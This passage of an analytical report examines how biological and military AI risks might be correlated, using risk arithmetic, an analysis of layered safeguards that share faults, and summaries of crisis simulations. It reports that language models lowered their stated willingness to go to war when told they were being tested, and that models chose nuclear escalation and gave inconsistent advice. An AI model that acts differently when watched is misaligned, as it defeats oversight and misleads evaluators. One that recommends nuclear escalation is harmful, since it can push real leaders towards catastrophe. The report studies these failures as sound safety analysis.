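Researchers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on its AI panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented a question that asked people to predict others' judgements.

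### Biological and military risks in the same survey

None of these surveys covered the links between biological and military risks. MIT's survey grouped biological weapons, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks in one category, but had no question on whether one made another more likely. In the institute's 2026 survey, forecasters named military systems and deliberate weaponisation as separate possible causes of a major AI-driven disaster, and considered military systems the more likely one. The 2022 tournament treated AI, nuclear war and pandemics as separate risks.

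The Federation's later report, *Converging Risks*, discusses how such dangers interact, but it is based on expert meetings, not a forecasting survey. In a survey, experts could estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in a year when two nuclear powers are in a military crisis and in a year when they are not. Equal estimates would mean that the experts see no connection between the two risks.

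## How correlation changes a risk estimate

If experts in such a survey gave a higher chance of an epidemic for crisis years, their answers would imply that biological and military risks are correlated. A government would then want to know how much the correlation changes the expected harm and whether to spend its money differently. Arithmetic can answer part of this even though nobody has measured the real probabilities. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks.

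### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies often calculate risk with a short formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the American disaster agency, calls this product "a widely used approach". In a 2005 study of terrorism, RAND defined each term. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way during a set period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage if it occurs. Consequence is the expected damage if the attack does any. For example, if the threat is 10% a year, the vulnerability is 50% and the consequence is 200 deaths, the risk is 10 deaths a year.

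The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the formula to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is the flow of the river, the vulnerability is the chance that the defences fail, and the consequence is the damage to buildings and people. The formula works fairly well for floods because the records are long and the river's flow does not depend on where the defences are weak.

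Terrorists look for weak points, so the threat to a target tends to rise with its vulnerability and with the damage an attack would do. For this reason the National Research Council concluded that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is an inadequate way to calculate terrorism risk. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its terms.

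Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all years are good and half are bad. In good years the threat is 0.1 and the vulnerability is 0.2. In bad years hostile groups are more active and the health service is overstretched, so the threat is 0.3 and the vulnerability is 0.6. A successful attack does 100 units of damage in any year. The risk is therefore 2 in a good year and 18 in a bad one, for an average of 10. An analyst who multiplied the average threat (0.2) by the average vulnerability (0.4) and the damage would underestimate it as 8.

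The missing 2 units come from the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here that is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and multiplying by 100 units of damage gives 10 units.

An error of this size can put hazards in the wrong order. A hazard correctly scored at 9 will rank above the one scored at 8, whose true risk is 10, and a government with enough money to deal with only one of them would choose the wrong one. Brown and Cox (2011) note in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to a defender of the formula, that correlations among the terms can reverse rankings in this way. They point out that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim that the formula sets priorities correctly.

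Correlation can also make the simple product too high. Suppose the government strengthens its defences whenever the threat rises, so that a threat of 0.1 goes with a vulnerability of 0.6, and a threat of 0.3 with a vulnerability of 0.2. The averages are the same as before, so the simple product is still 8, but the true risk is now 6.

RAND's definitions avoid the mistake if people apply them strictly. Vulnerability is the chance of damage given that an attack occurs, so it should be averaged over attacks, but the original example averaged it over years. Three-quarters of the attacks in that example occur in bad years, which makes the vulnerability 0.5, and 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 gives the correct answer of 10. Models such as Righetti's, which multiply the probabilities of the steps towards an epidemic, need the same care. People who have mastered the necessary knowledge are probably better than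 average in the laboratory, so the probability for the laboratory step should be the probability that they succeed, rather than the average for everyone who might try.

### Opponents who react

The National Research Council accepts that analysts could multiply conditional probabilities of this kind. Its deeper objection is that the terms are linked by feedback, so a choice that changes one also changes the others. When a government protects one target, an estimate that ignores feedback will overstate the benefit if attackers switch to another target and understate it if they give up altogether.

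Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, use an invented case to show how much this can matter. Attackers can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. With no defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly for both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

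Plan B looks like the obvious choice for the attackers, and if they always chose it, preparing for it alone would save 540,000 lives on average. But suppose they can find out beforehand whether plan B will work, and will switch to plan A if it won't. Preparing for plan B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, but preparing partly for both now saves 576,000. The defenders had the right probabilities of success, but they also needed to consider what the attackers could learn.

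Cox instead prefers a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. The National Research Council recommended exploring such methods, but noted in 2010 that fully game-theoretic versions were not ready for realistically complex problems.

These criticisms apply most directly to deliberate attacks, in which an attacker can target a weak point. Laboratory accidents and software errors are not targeted, but they can still be correlated with other dangers because the same conditions may make several things go wrong.

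### Two hazards in a tense world

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of all years are tense because major powers are hostile to one another. Tension raises the chance of both a biological incident and a military crisis involving AI. Within any year, calm or tense, neither event affects the chance of the other.

| Illustrative figures | Share of years | Chance of a biological incident | Chance of a military AI crisis | Chance of both |
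|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm years | 75% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Tense years | 25% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All years | 100% | 2% | 4% | 0.14% |

If the two events were independent, both would occur in 0.08% of years (2% × 4%), or about once in 1,250 years. The shared tension raises this to 0.14%, or about once in 714 years. Nearly nine-tenths of the years in which both events occur are tense.

Correlation slightly lowers the chance of at least one event in a given year, from 5.92% to 5.86%. Over 10,000 years, there would be about 200 incidents and 400 crises with or without correlation. With correlation, both would occur in the same year 14 times instead of 8, so the 600 events would fall in 586 different years instead of 592.

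Correlation may not change expected harm. Suppose that an incident and a crisis each do 100 units of damage, and that both in the same year do 200. The expected damage is 6 units a year with or without correlation, because the expected number of incidents and crises is the same.

Correlation raises expected damage only if the two events do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. That could happen if, for example, a government busy with a military crisis responded late to an outbreak. If both events in the same year caused 500 units of damage instead of 200, the expected damage would be 6.24 units with independent events and 6.42 with correlated ones, about 3% more. Even if the joint damage were 1,200 units, correlation would raise the expected damage by only about 9%, from 6.8 to 7.4. If the two events partly damaged the same things, so that together they did less than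 200 units, correlation would lower the expected damage.

So a correlation of this strength is a weak reason to think that the total risk is much larger than separate assessments suggest. It matters more to people who have to prepare for the worst year. If a country has one emergency team that can handle either event but not both, the team would be overwhelmed 75% more often than the country would expect if it assumed the events were independent. A disaster fund large enough for only one event would also run out more often than expected.

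### Common cause and causation

An earthquake can break a levee and a water main on the same day. The earthquake is the common cause of both failures, so strengthening the levee would not protect the water main. One failure can also cause another, as in the National Research Council's example of California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, which supplies much of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. An earthquake there could breach the levees, let in salt water and interrupt the supply for perhaps nine months. Stronger levees would therefore protect the water supply.

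In the tense-world example, international tension makes both biological incidents and military crises more likely, but neither causes the other. In a tense year the chance of a crisis is 10% whether or not there has been an incident. But someone who didn't separate tense years from the rest would find crises in 7% of the years with an incident and 3.9% of the years without one, and could easily conclude that incidents cause crises.

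Halving incidents would be worthwhile and would halve the number of years with both events, but crises would still occur in 4% of years. Reducing tension would help with both hazards. If tense years were half as common, the chance of an incident would fall to 1.5%, of a crisis to 3%, and of both to 0.08%. Tension is one possible common cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may also become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure.

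Suppose instead that an incident itself raises the chance of a crisis that year to 20%, perhaps because one government suspects another of an attack. If crises still occur in 4% of years overall, their chance in a year without an incident is about 3.7%. Both events would then occur in 0.4% of years (2% × 20%), five times the figure for independent events. Halving the number of incidents would now cut the yearly chance of a crisis from 4% to about 3.8%.

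That reduction in crises is small because nine-tenths of the crises in the example happen without an incident. It could still be the main benefit of preventing incidents if crises are much more destructive. If a crisis did 50 times as much damage as an incident, preventing incidents would avoid about eight times as much damage from crises as from the incidents themselves. A health ministry that counted only the disease it prevented would then greatly undervalue its work.

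The choice between these two models therefore matters more for policy than the strength of the correlation does, and the survey question about crisis years could not settle it. Experts who believed in the common cause would put the chance of an incident at 3.5% in crisis years and 1.9% in other years. Experts who believed that incidents cause crises would answer 10% and 1.7%. A stronger common cause could also produce this wider gap, so the gap would not establish causation. A better question would describe two equally tense years, one with an incident and one without, and ask experts to estimate the chance of a crisis after the incident and the chance in the other year. If the two estimates differed, the experts would be expressing a belief about causation. Both mechanisms could also operate at once.

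### Safeguards that fail together

Correlation can matter far more for safeguards than for the two hazards. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also run a separate filter over its answers. If, for example, each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, 1% of those requests will get past both.

Now suppose that a shared fault disables both layers in 5% of cases, perhaps because the developers built both from the same incomplete list of dangerous topics. Each layer still misses 10% of requests overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. Together, the layers miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3% of all requests. The second layer has cut the miss rate by roughly half, rather than the nine-tenths the company might have expected.

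A company that tested each layer separately would find the same 10% miss rate with or without the shared fault. It might then add a third layer of the same kind, which would reduce the combined miss rate only from 5.3% to 5.0%. If the third layer instead missed 30% of requests, but independently of the other two, the combined rate would fall to 1.6%. When safeguards share a weakness, adding a mediocre one that works differently can therefore reduce risk more than adding another good one of the same type.

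In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses of this kind among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They considered seven conditions that might make each technique fail, such as a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. The three techniques that take the fewest resources to apply to current models shared almost all their weaknesses, largely because they rely on the same training process. Techniques with fewer shared weaknesses tended to take more resources or to make the system less capable.

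Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged whether each condition could defeat each technique but did not estimate how often it would. They also studied AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, which is a different problem from people asking for dangerous biological help. The study is a good reason to check whether biological safeguards share faults, but it does not show that they do.

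The nuclear industry has measured shared failures for decades. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard measure, the share of failure events in which a given number of backup components fail from the same cause. If one of 100 failure events in pairs of pumps disabled both pumps, the measure for double failures would be 1%. One of the paper's estimates for motor-driven pumps is 1.07%. The figure rises to 3.47% for failures with environmental causes, such as fire or extreme temperature, which can easily affect neighbouring machines.

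The example of two AI safeguards is pessimistic by this standard, because the shared fault accounts for about a third of the cases in which at least one layer fails. If the share were 1%, as it is for the pumps, about 1.2% of requests would get past both layers, which is close to the figure for independent layers.

However, AI safeguards, unlike pumps, face people who are trying to defeat them. Someone who discovers a shared fault can use it again and tell others about it. If half of all dangerous requests exploited the fault, the two layers together would miss about half of the total. Cox's objection was about this kind of correlation between threat and vulnerability, where more attacks come where the defence is weakest. A miss rate measured on a random set of requests could therefore greatly understate how often determined attackers would succeed.

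### What real estimates would need

To replace the invented numbers for the two hazards, researchers would first need an agreed way to measure tension between major powers. They would then need the rates of biological incidents and military AI crises at each level of tension, evidence on whether an incident changes the chance of a crisis at a given level, and an estimate of how much extra damage the two do when they coincide.

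Historical records cannot provide most of this information. In the tense-world example, a century of perfect records would have an 87% chance of containing no year with both events, compared with 92% if the events were independent. Researchers who found no such year would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the hazards were correlated. Military AI has also existed in its present form for much less than a century.

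The National Research Council lists expert opinion, simulations and historical data as sources for estimating terrorist threats. With little historical data, analysts have to rely on expert opinion and simulations. Brown and Cox are sceptical of experts, citing research from 2005 in which specialists' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. That research predates most of the work with superforecasters, so it may understate what careful forecasting can achieve.

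JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never happened. It recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that people can test. Safeguards are a good candidate, because a company could run the same 1,000 test requests through two layers and count how many both miss. In the illustrative case, it would expect about 10 if the layers were independent and about 53 if they had the shared fault, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The company would have to keep the result for each request, since it could not calculate the overlap from each layer's average.

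Such a test would find only the faults that its requests trigger. If the developers overlooked a topic when building both layers, they may overlook it again when writing the test. People who had no part in building the safeguards should therefore write at least some of the requests.

As safety improves, even good records can provide less evidence for estimating how often backups will fail together in future, because there are fewer failures to record. The database that Ma and colleagues describe contains 164 shared failures at American nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020.

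### The case for the simple formula

RAND acknowledged in 2005 that risks probably depend on one another, but still saw two advantages in the formula. It lets people compare risks to very different targets, such as an airport and an electricity substation, on one scale. It also connects each term to a way of reducing risk. Intelligence work can reduce the threat, stronger protection can reduce vulnerability, and emergency preparation can reduce the consequences. The National Research Council also thought the three terms were a suitable way to think about risk, though it rejected multiplying them for terrorism.

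Brown and Cox want analysts to abandon the formula. They argue that nobody has shown it leads to better decisions than choosing at random, and that better methods already exist. Their demand for evidence is fair, but their alternatives also require a model of what attackers know and want, and for biological attacks that model may be as uncertain as the threat itself.

In a rough comparison of risks, the error from ignoring correlation may be small compared with the other errors. Multiplying averages gave 8 instead of 10 in the first example, an underestimate of 20%. The National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 is common even in well-established risk assessments, and Righetti's range for bioterrorism was wider still. With that much uncertainty, scores of 8 and 9 are effectively the same, and their order is not a sound basis for a decision. Scores of 1 and 100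 probably do reflect a real difference.

Problems often start when officials treat a rough score as a measurement. The National Research Council criticised a presentation that used made-up data for part of Chicago to show that extra security produced "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". A 20% error in each of the two underlying scores could have reversed the result.

Correlation is a much bigger problem when most of the danger falls in rare bad periods. Suppose threat and vulnerability are both 0.01 in 99 years out of 100 and both 0.9 in the remaining year, with a consequence of 100. Each has an average of 0.0189, so multiplying the averages gives a risk of about 0.036. The true average risk is about 0.82, roughly 23 times higher. People who worry about an epidemic during a confrontation between major powers are thinking of this kind of situation, and a formula that multiplies averages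 could miss most of the risk.

An analyst can avoid that error and still use the formula by applying it separately to calm and tense periods, then weighting each result by how common that kind of period is. This takes two sets of estimates instead of one, and the analyst has to decide what would be different in a crisis, which isn't necessary when working with averages.

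## How biological and military AI risks are linked

Analysts have suggested six ways in which biological and military AI risks could be linked. Rivalry between states could make both risks worse, and so could a flaw in an AI model that laboratories and armed forces both use. A government could mistake an outbreak for an attack, mistake a rival's defensive research for a weapons programme, or accuse a rival based on false data. An epidemic could also weaken a country's armed forces and government.

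Most of these links have several steps, and the evidence for the steps varies. Some are documented (they have happened in the real world), some are simulated (they have happened only in an exercise or experiment), and others are only argued. A link can therefore include a well-documented step and still be unproven as a whole.

### The argument that AI risks cut across domains

For decades governments have dealt with nuclear weapons, disease and conventional war through separate treaties and institutions. In *Converging Risks*, published in May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists argues that AI makes this separation harder to justify. AI can strengthen an attacker, add weak points to complicated systems and leave less time to respond, so it can raise threat, vulnerability and consequence together. It also connects systems that used to be separate. For example, a cyberattack on a power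 grid could shut down the software an army uses to analyse intelligence, even if the attacker was not targeting the army.

The Federation drew on workshops with more than 300 participants and did not try to measure how often one danger leads to another. It acknowledges that the evidence is limited because there are few if any real cases of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis.

The Federation's argument is more developed for cyber and nuclear risks than for biology. It describes three ways a conflict could spread from one domain to another, none of which begins with a disease. A conventional strike could hit systems that also control nuclear weapons, a cyberattack could provoke a military response, and an influence campaign could change how leaders interpret events. The Federation separately warns that early warning systems may have difficulty distinguishing a natural outbreak from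 an engineered one, especially if data are scarce or someone has tampered with them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* also argues against examining each technology in isolation. It divides the risks into "convergence by technology" and "convergence by security environment", but does not define either type. The first seems to cover cases where AI adds to what another technology can do, as when a model helps to design a protein. The second seems to cover cases where AI changes the conditions in which governments handle some other danger, for instance by giving them less time. The distinction is useful because safeguards in a model or a laboratory might reduce the first kind of risk, while reducing the second probably requires communication between governments.

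Each of the Future of Life Institute's examples pairs AI with one other danger, such as biological or nuclear weapons. The case for joint assessment depends on those other dangers affecting each other, which the examples do not show. The institute also funded the Federation's report, so the two publications are not independent support for the same idea.

### Rivalry between states

If two governments each fear that the other is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, both may give their armed forces new AI systems sooner and with less testing. The same fear could lead them to speed up funding for biotechnology and refuse limits on it that might help the other side. It would then increase the risks they take in both fields, even if neither field had affected the other.

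The military side of this link is fairly well documented. The Federation describes how the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which has responded by speeding up its own chip and AI industries, and how the war in Ukraine has accelerated the experimental use of drones and autonomous systems. It adds that organisations often measure success by how many AI systems they deploy, or how quickly, which rewards cutting tests short. Leaders who think a rival is about to gain a permanent lead also have a reason to relax safety rules or disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure, even if they are mistaken about the lead.

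The evidence that rivalry reduces restraint in biology is much weaker. During the Cold War the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, but the United States gave up its own. This half of the link has therefore been argued but not shown. If it is true, rivalry would be a common cause of both risks, like the tension in the earlier worked example.

### Shared models and infrastructure

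Laboratories and armed forces both use general-purpose AI models, so a flaw in one model could mislead both biologists and intelligence analysts. Private companies build many of the best models, and the Federation mentions a dispute in February 2026 between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over the company's rules for using its models.

One experiment suggests that models from many companies share at least one weakness. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios set five factors to either high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the model that it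 was being tested for alignment with human values.

That sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models from 13 developers. One model's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without it, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The shift occurred mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, and there was no clear evidence that civilian deaths counted for more.

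A safety test that a model can recognise may therefore give a falsely reassuring result, which is also a worry in biology testing. Some models Chupilkin tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, have also featured in biology tests or trials. Nobody has shown that a similar sentence changes their answers about biology. But if it did, a health agency and a defence ministry testing the same model separately could both be misled and have no reason to compare results.

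Model theft is a more speculative link between biological and military risks. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's controls and use it for laboratory advice or military planning. No public case shows one theft leading to both kinds of harm. Armed forces may also use modified models on separate networks, so a flaw in the public version might not affect them.

Shared infrastructure could matter as much as shared models. The Federation points out that data centres and undersea cables have become potential targets in recent conflicts, and that it is unclear whether military or civilian users would get priority if computing power were scarce in a crisis. A country facing an epidemic and a military confrontation at the same time might need the same data centres for both.

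### An outbreak during a military crisis

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a standoff when an unfamiliar disease appears near one side's main naval base. Early tests are ambiguous. Officials on that side ask an AI system to summarise the reports and rank the possible explanations, and it ranks a deliberate attack first. The officials put their forces on alert as a precaution. The other government knows it released nothing, so when it sees the alert, it suspects its rival is using the disease as a pretext for war.

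The standoff can make the same laboratory result look far more incriminating. Suppose a genetic analysis flags 90% of engineered pathogens as suspicious, but also 5% of natural ones. If officials initially think there is a 1% chance that the outbreak is an attack, a suspicious result should raise their estimate to about 15%. If the standoff has led them to start at 10%, the same result should raise it to about 67%. Their reasoning would be correct in both cases, but if they had started at 10% out of fear and without good evidence, they would now believe an attack was likely because of an assumption they had never checked.

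Having time for a second, independent analysis would make a large difference. If it had the same error rates as the first and found nothing suspicious, the 67% probability should fall to about 17%. A government that acted after the first result would not have that information.

AI could shorten the time available to officials. The Federation argues that faster analysis creates an expectation of a faster response, that leaders may treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and that a delay can look like weakness. AI could also give officials more time by helping scientists identify the pathogen sooner. Which effect is larger would depend on whether officials used the time saved to check the information or to act earlier.

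Some of these steps have been documented separately. It took about 15 years to establish the origin of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Military warning systems have also produced false alarms, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disregarded a satellite warning of an American missile attack. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that doubt about who caused an outbreak would make it harder for commanders to choose a proportionate response and help an enemy trying to stay below the threshold of open biological warfare.

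In 2022, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit in Washington, simulated part of the problem in an exercise with the Munich Security Conference. In the scenario, a biological attack on cattle in a fictional country caused a disease that spread to people and killed more than 120 million over 20 months. Cyber-intrusions into public health systems and difficulty tracing the source hampered the response. The organisers wrote these obstacles into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that they are likely. The full sequence from a misread outbreak to military escalation is still supported only by argument.

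### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what AI models advise in a military crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more realistic concern is that models will influence the assessments and options leaders see.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action at the same time as its opponent. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

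In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or put nuclear forces on alert. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86%. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, this is the most directly relevant experimental evidence on the worry about shorter decision times.

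The software also occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. It disclosed the change only to that model. Twice, a replacement turned a severe nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. A laboratory leak during a standoff could create a similar imbalance of information, because the government responsible might know the leak was an accident while its rival saw only the disease.

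A larger study found that models chose nuclear options less often. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed, put every version to each model five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and most of these recommended threats.

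The task probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions, while Payne's models reacted to each other over many turns and could provoke each other. The two studies also used mostly different models, and both sets are now well behind the best available. Neither study's percentages show how AI in general would behave.

The models' inconsistency may be a more useful finding than any one rate. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models chose a move in a fictional contest over a scarce resource, and only the language of the prompt varied. Some recommended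 a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. An officer who asked a model for advice once would not know whether it would answer differently if asked again or in another language.

These studies provide evidence from simulations that AI advice can be aggressive and unstable in a crisis, which would make a misread outbreak more dangerous. None of them was designed to test what a model advises when an unexplained disease appears during a standoff, and they do not show that models are likely to misread an outbreak.

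### False data and suspicions about research

Tampered evidence could also lead a government to accuse a rival. DiEuliis and colleagues describe how an adversary might use AI to generate false public health data, either to hide an outbreak's origin or to raise a false alarm. Someone could then use the data to accuse a competitor of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which might cause a political crisis or help justify military action.

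Part of this link has a documented precedent in the Iraq war, because one man's invented account of mobile weapons facilities helped make the case for it. His account involved no AI or health data. There is no documented case of AI-generated surveillance data leading to an accusation about biological weapons, so the modern form of the link rests only on argument.

The possibility of false data could also protect a guilty government. The Federation warns that suspecting someone has compromised an intelligence system can be damaging even if nobody has. A government that had released a pathogen could claim that its accusers' data were fake, and other countries might find this hard to rule out.

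DiEuliis and colleagues recommend connecting public health and defence intelligence networks so that analysts are more likely to notice manipulated data. This would help if the two networks collected their evidence independently, because a false pattern in one would be missing from the other. But if both came to depend on the same feed, analysts would see the false pattern twice and might take the second sighting as confirmation, much as American agencies did over Iraq.

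Peaceful research can also create suspicion. Suppose a country preparing vaccines uses AI to predict how a virus might evade immunity. A rival fears that the work is for a weapon and secretly starts its own weapons programme as a precaution. The first country discovers this and concludes that it was right to be worried. Political scientists call this spiral a security dilemma, and it can begin even if neither side wants biological weapons.

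Such suspicion is sometimes reasonable. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme in nominally civilian organisations, and DiEuliis and colleagues warn that technically advanced states could use AI to develop biological agents "under a guise of compliance". False accusations about foreign research are also documented, including the Russian and Chinese disinformation discussed at the Livermore workshop. AI could make matters worse, although this has been argued but not documented. Work on a computer leaves fewer visible signs than a production plant, so an innocent country would find it harder to prove its innocence.

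### Epidemics that weaken armed forces

The simplest link is that epidemics make military personnel ill. In March 2020, COVID-19 spread through the American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt. More than 1,000 of its nearly 5,000 crew caught the virus, and the ship spent about two months in Guam. An epidemic can also distract a government, use up its emergency budget and reduce public trust in it.

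Senior defence and health leaders met in Malaysia in June 2026 for an exercise on a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, ran the exercise with RAND and Brown University. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* reports that the defence leaders saw benefits for the readiness of their forces and for deterring biological attacks, as well as for public health.

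The damage epidemics do to armed forces is documented, but whether an epidemic would increase the risks of military AI is less clear and rests only on argument. A force that had lost many of its analysts to illness might rely more on automated assessments and check them less, and a rival might see an opportunity to attack. But an epidemic that weakened both sides could also make them less willing to fight.

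### The Munich exercise

The best-known recent exercise on AI and biology took place at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. NTI took 14 senior figures from government, industry, research and public health through a fictional pandemic in three stages, in which an extremist group that included trained scientists had used biological AI tools to engineer a virus (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*).

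In the first stage, the disease had killed 821 people in 13 countries, and scientists had found signs of genetic engineering. In the second stage, set four weeks later, nearly 10,000 people had died and the authorities had identified the group responsible. In the third stage, set a year after that, there had been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. Participants then acted as members of an international commission and debated how to prevent this from happening again.

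The participants considered the scenario plausible and wanted governments to act soon. They agreed that AI was reducing the scientific barriers to biological weapons, though some thought practical obstacles would remain. One participant suggested that AI might help non-state groups most with attack and states most with defence.

The exercise provides little evidence about the links with military risk, because its scenario left out the conditions that would create them. The attackers were a non-state group, and the authorities identified them within a month, so participants never had to decide whether to blame a rival government while the evidence was unclear.

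A scenario can show what people would do in a particular situation, but not how likely the situation is. The organisers decided before the exercise began that the attack would succeed, AI would help and the virus would spread around the world. The 60 million deaths were therefore part of the story participants received, not a result of their discussion. The same is true of wargames with language models. If a model recommends nuclear options in 8% of its answers to crisis scenarios, that does not mean 8% of real crises would become nuclear.

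Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. If a story has five uncertain steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. Several participants in Munich described the scenario as a low-probability event, but NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, a short summary for a wider audience, omits their assessment and calls the scenario "a plausible near-term risk".

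### The case for separate assessment

Different people create the two kinds of risk. A biological attack might come from a small group and an accident from a university laboratory, whereas armed forces and their suppliers decide how to use military AI, so a rule that works for one risk may be useless for the other. The participants in Munich wanted measures designed for each type of actor and, Severance and colleagues report, had little interest in entirely new regimes. None of the four recommendations NTI drew from the exercise concerns military AI.

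The law also differs, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, while no treaty bans military AI and most governments want to keep using it. Joint negotiations could stall over military AI, the harder subject. The two subjects also require largely different expertise, such as interpreting genomes for one and judging the reliability of targeting systems for the other.

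A more serious objection is that joint assessment could turn public health into a military matter. Countries may report outbreaks more slowly if they think foreign intelligence agencies will study the reports for signs of weakness or guilt. Patients and health workers may also stop cooperating. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and many parents became suspicious of real vaccinators.

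Finally, nobody has measured a correlation between the two risks. Even the fairly strong correlation in the earlier worked example changed the expected damage only slightly. An office that looked for links everywhere might spend its time on dramatic combinations and neglect more likely problems in each field.

### Which links justify joint assessment now

These objections are good reasons not to merge the institutions, but weaker reasons to avoid joint work on particular questions. An office that tests AI models can share a result with both a health agency and a defence ministry without either taking over the other's job. Health officials can tell military officers how certain they are about an outbreak's origin without handing over patients' records. Because the historical record is so short, the lack of a measured correlation is only weak evidence that the risks are independent.

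| Link | Documented | Simulated | Argued only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Faster adoption of military AI | None found | Less restraint in biotechnology |
| Shared models | Laboratories and armed forces use general-purpose models | Models from 13 developers change their answers when told of a test | One flaw or theft harms both fields |
| Misread outbreak | Slow attribution and false military warnings | Aggressive and inconsistent AI advice in crises | An outbreak leads to military escalation |
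| False surveillance data | Invented evidence helped to justify a war | Cyber-intrusions hamper an epidemic response | AI-altered health data lead to an accusation |
| Suspicion of biodefence | False accusations about foreign research | None found | AI makes the suspicion worse |
| Weakened forces | Illness puts a warship out of action | None found | Military AI becomes more dangerous as a result |

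Biological and military AI risks are easiest to assess together when they involve the same model, because testers can compare results with little effort. If biology testers find that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the people evaluating it for military use should know.

The risk of a misread outbreak also justifies joint work now, even though the full sequence has never happened, because the possible damage is enormous and preparation is cheap compared with most military spending. Governments could decide in advance which laboratories would check a suspicious result, how health officials would report their uncertainty to commanders, and how to contact a rival before raising the alert level. These procedures would also help expose false surveillance data, so it makes sense to plan for both problems together.

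The other three links do not yet need a joint assessment of AI. Health and defence officials should plan together for epidemics among troops, as they did in the CEPI exercise, but they can do so without settling what AI contributes. Diplomats already deal with rivalry and with suspicions about biodefence. More evidence that AI is making either problem worse in biology would strengthen the case for including both in a joint assessment.

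Researchers could run a better exercise to test whether officials are more likely to wrongly blame a rival country for an outbreak during a military standoff. They could give 40 teams of officials the same ambiguous outbreak, tell a random half that their country was in a standoff, and count how many teams in each half blamed the rival. They could also give half the teams in each group an AI adviser to see whether it made false accusations more or less common.

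## Recorded misuse and the safeguards built into AI models

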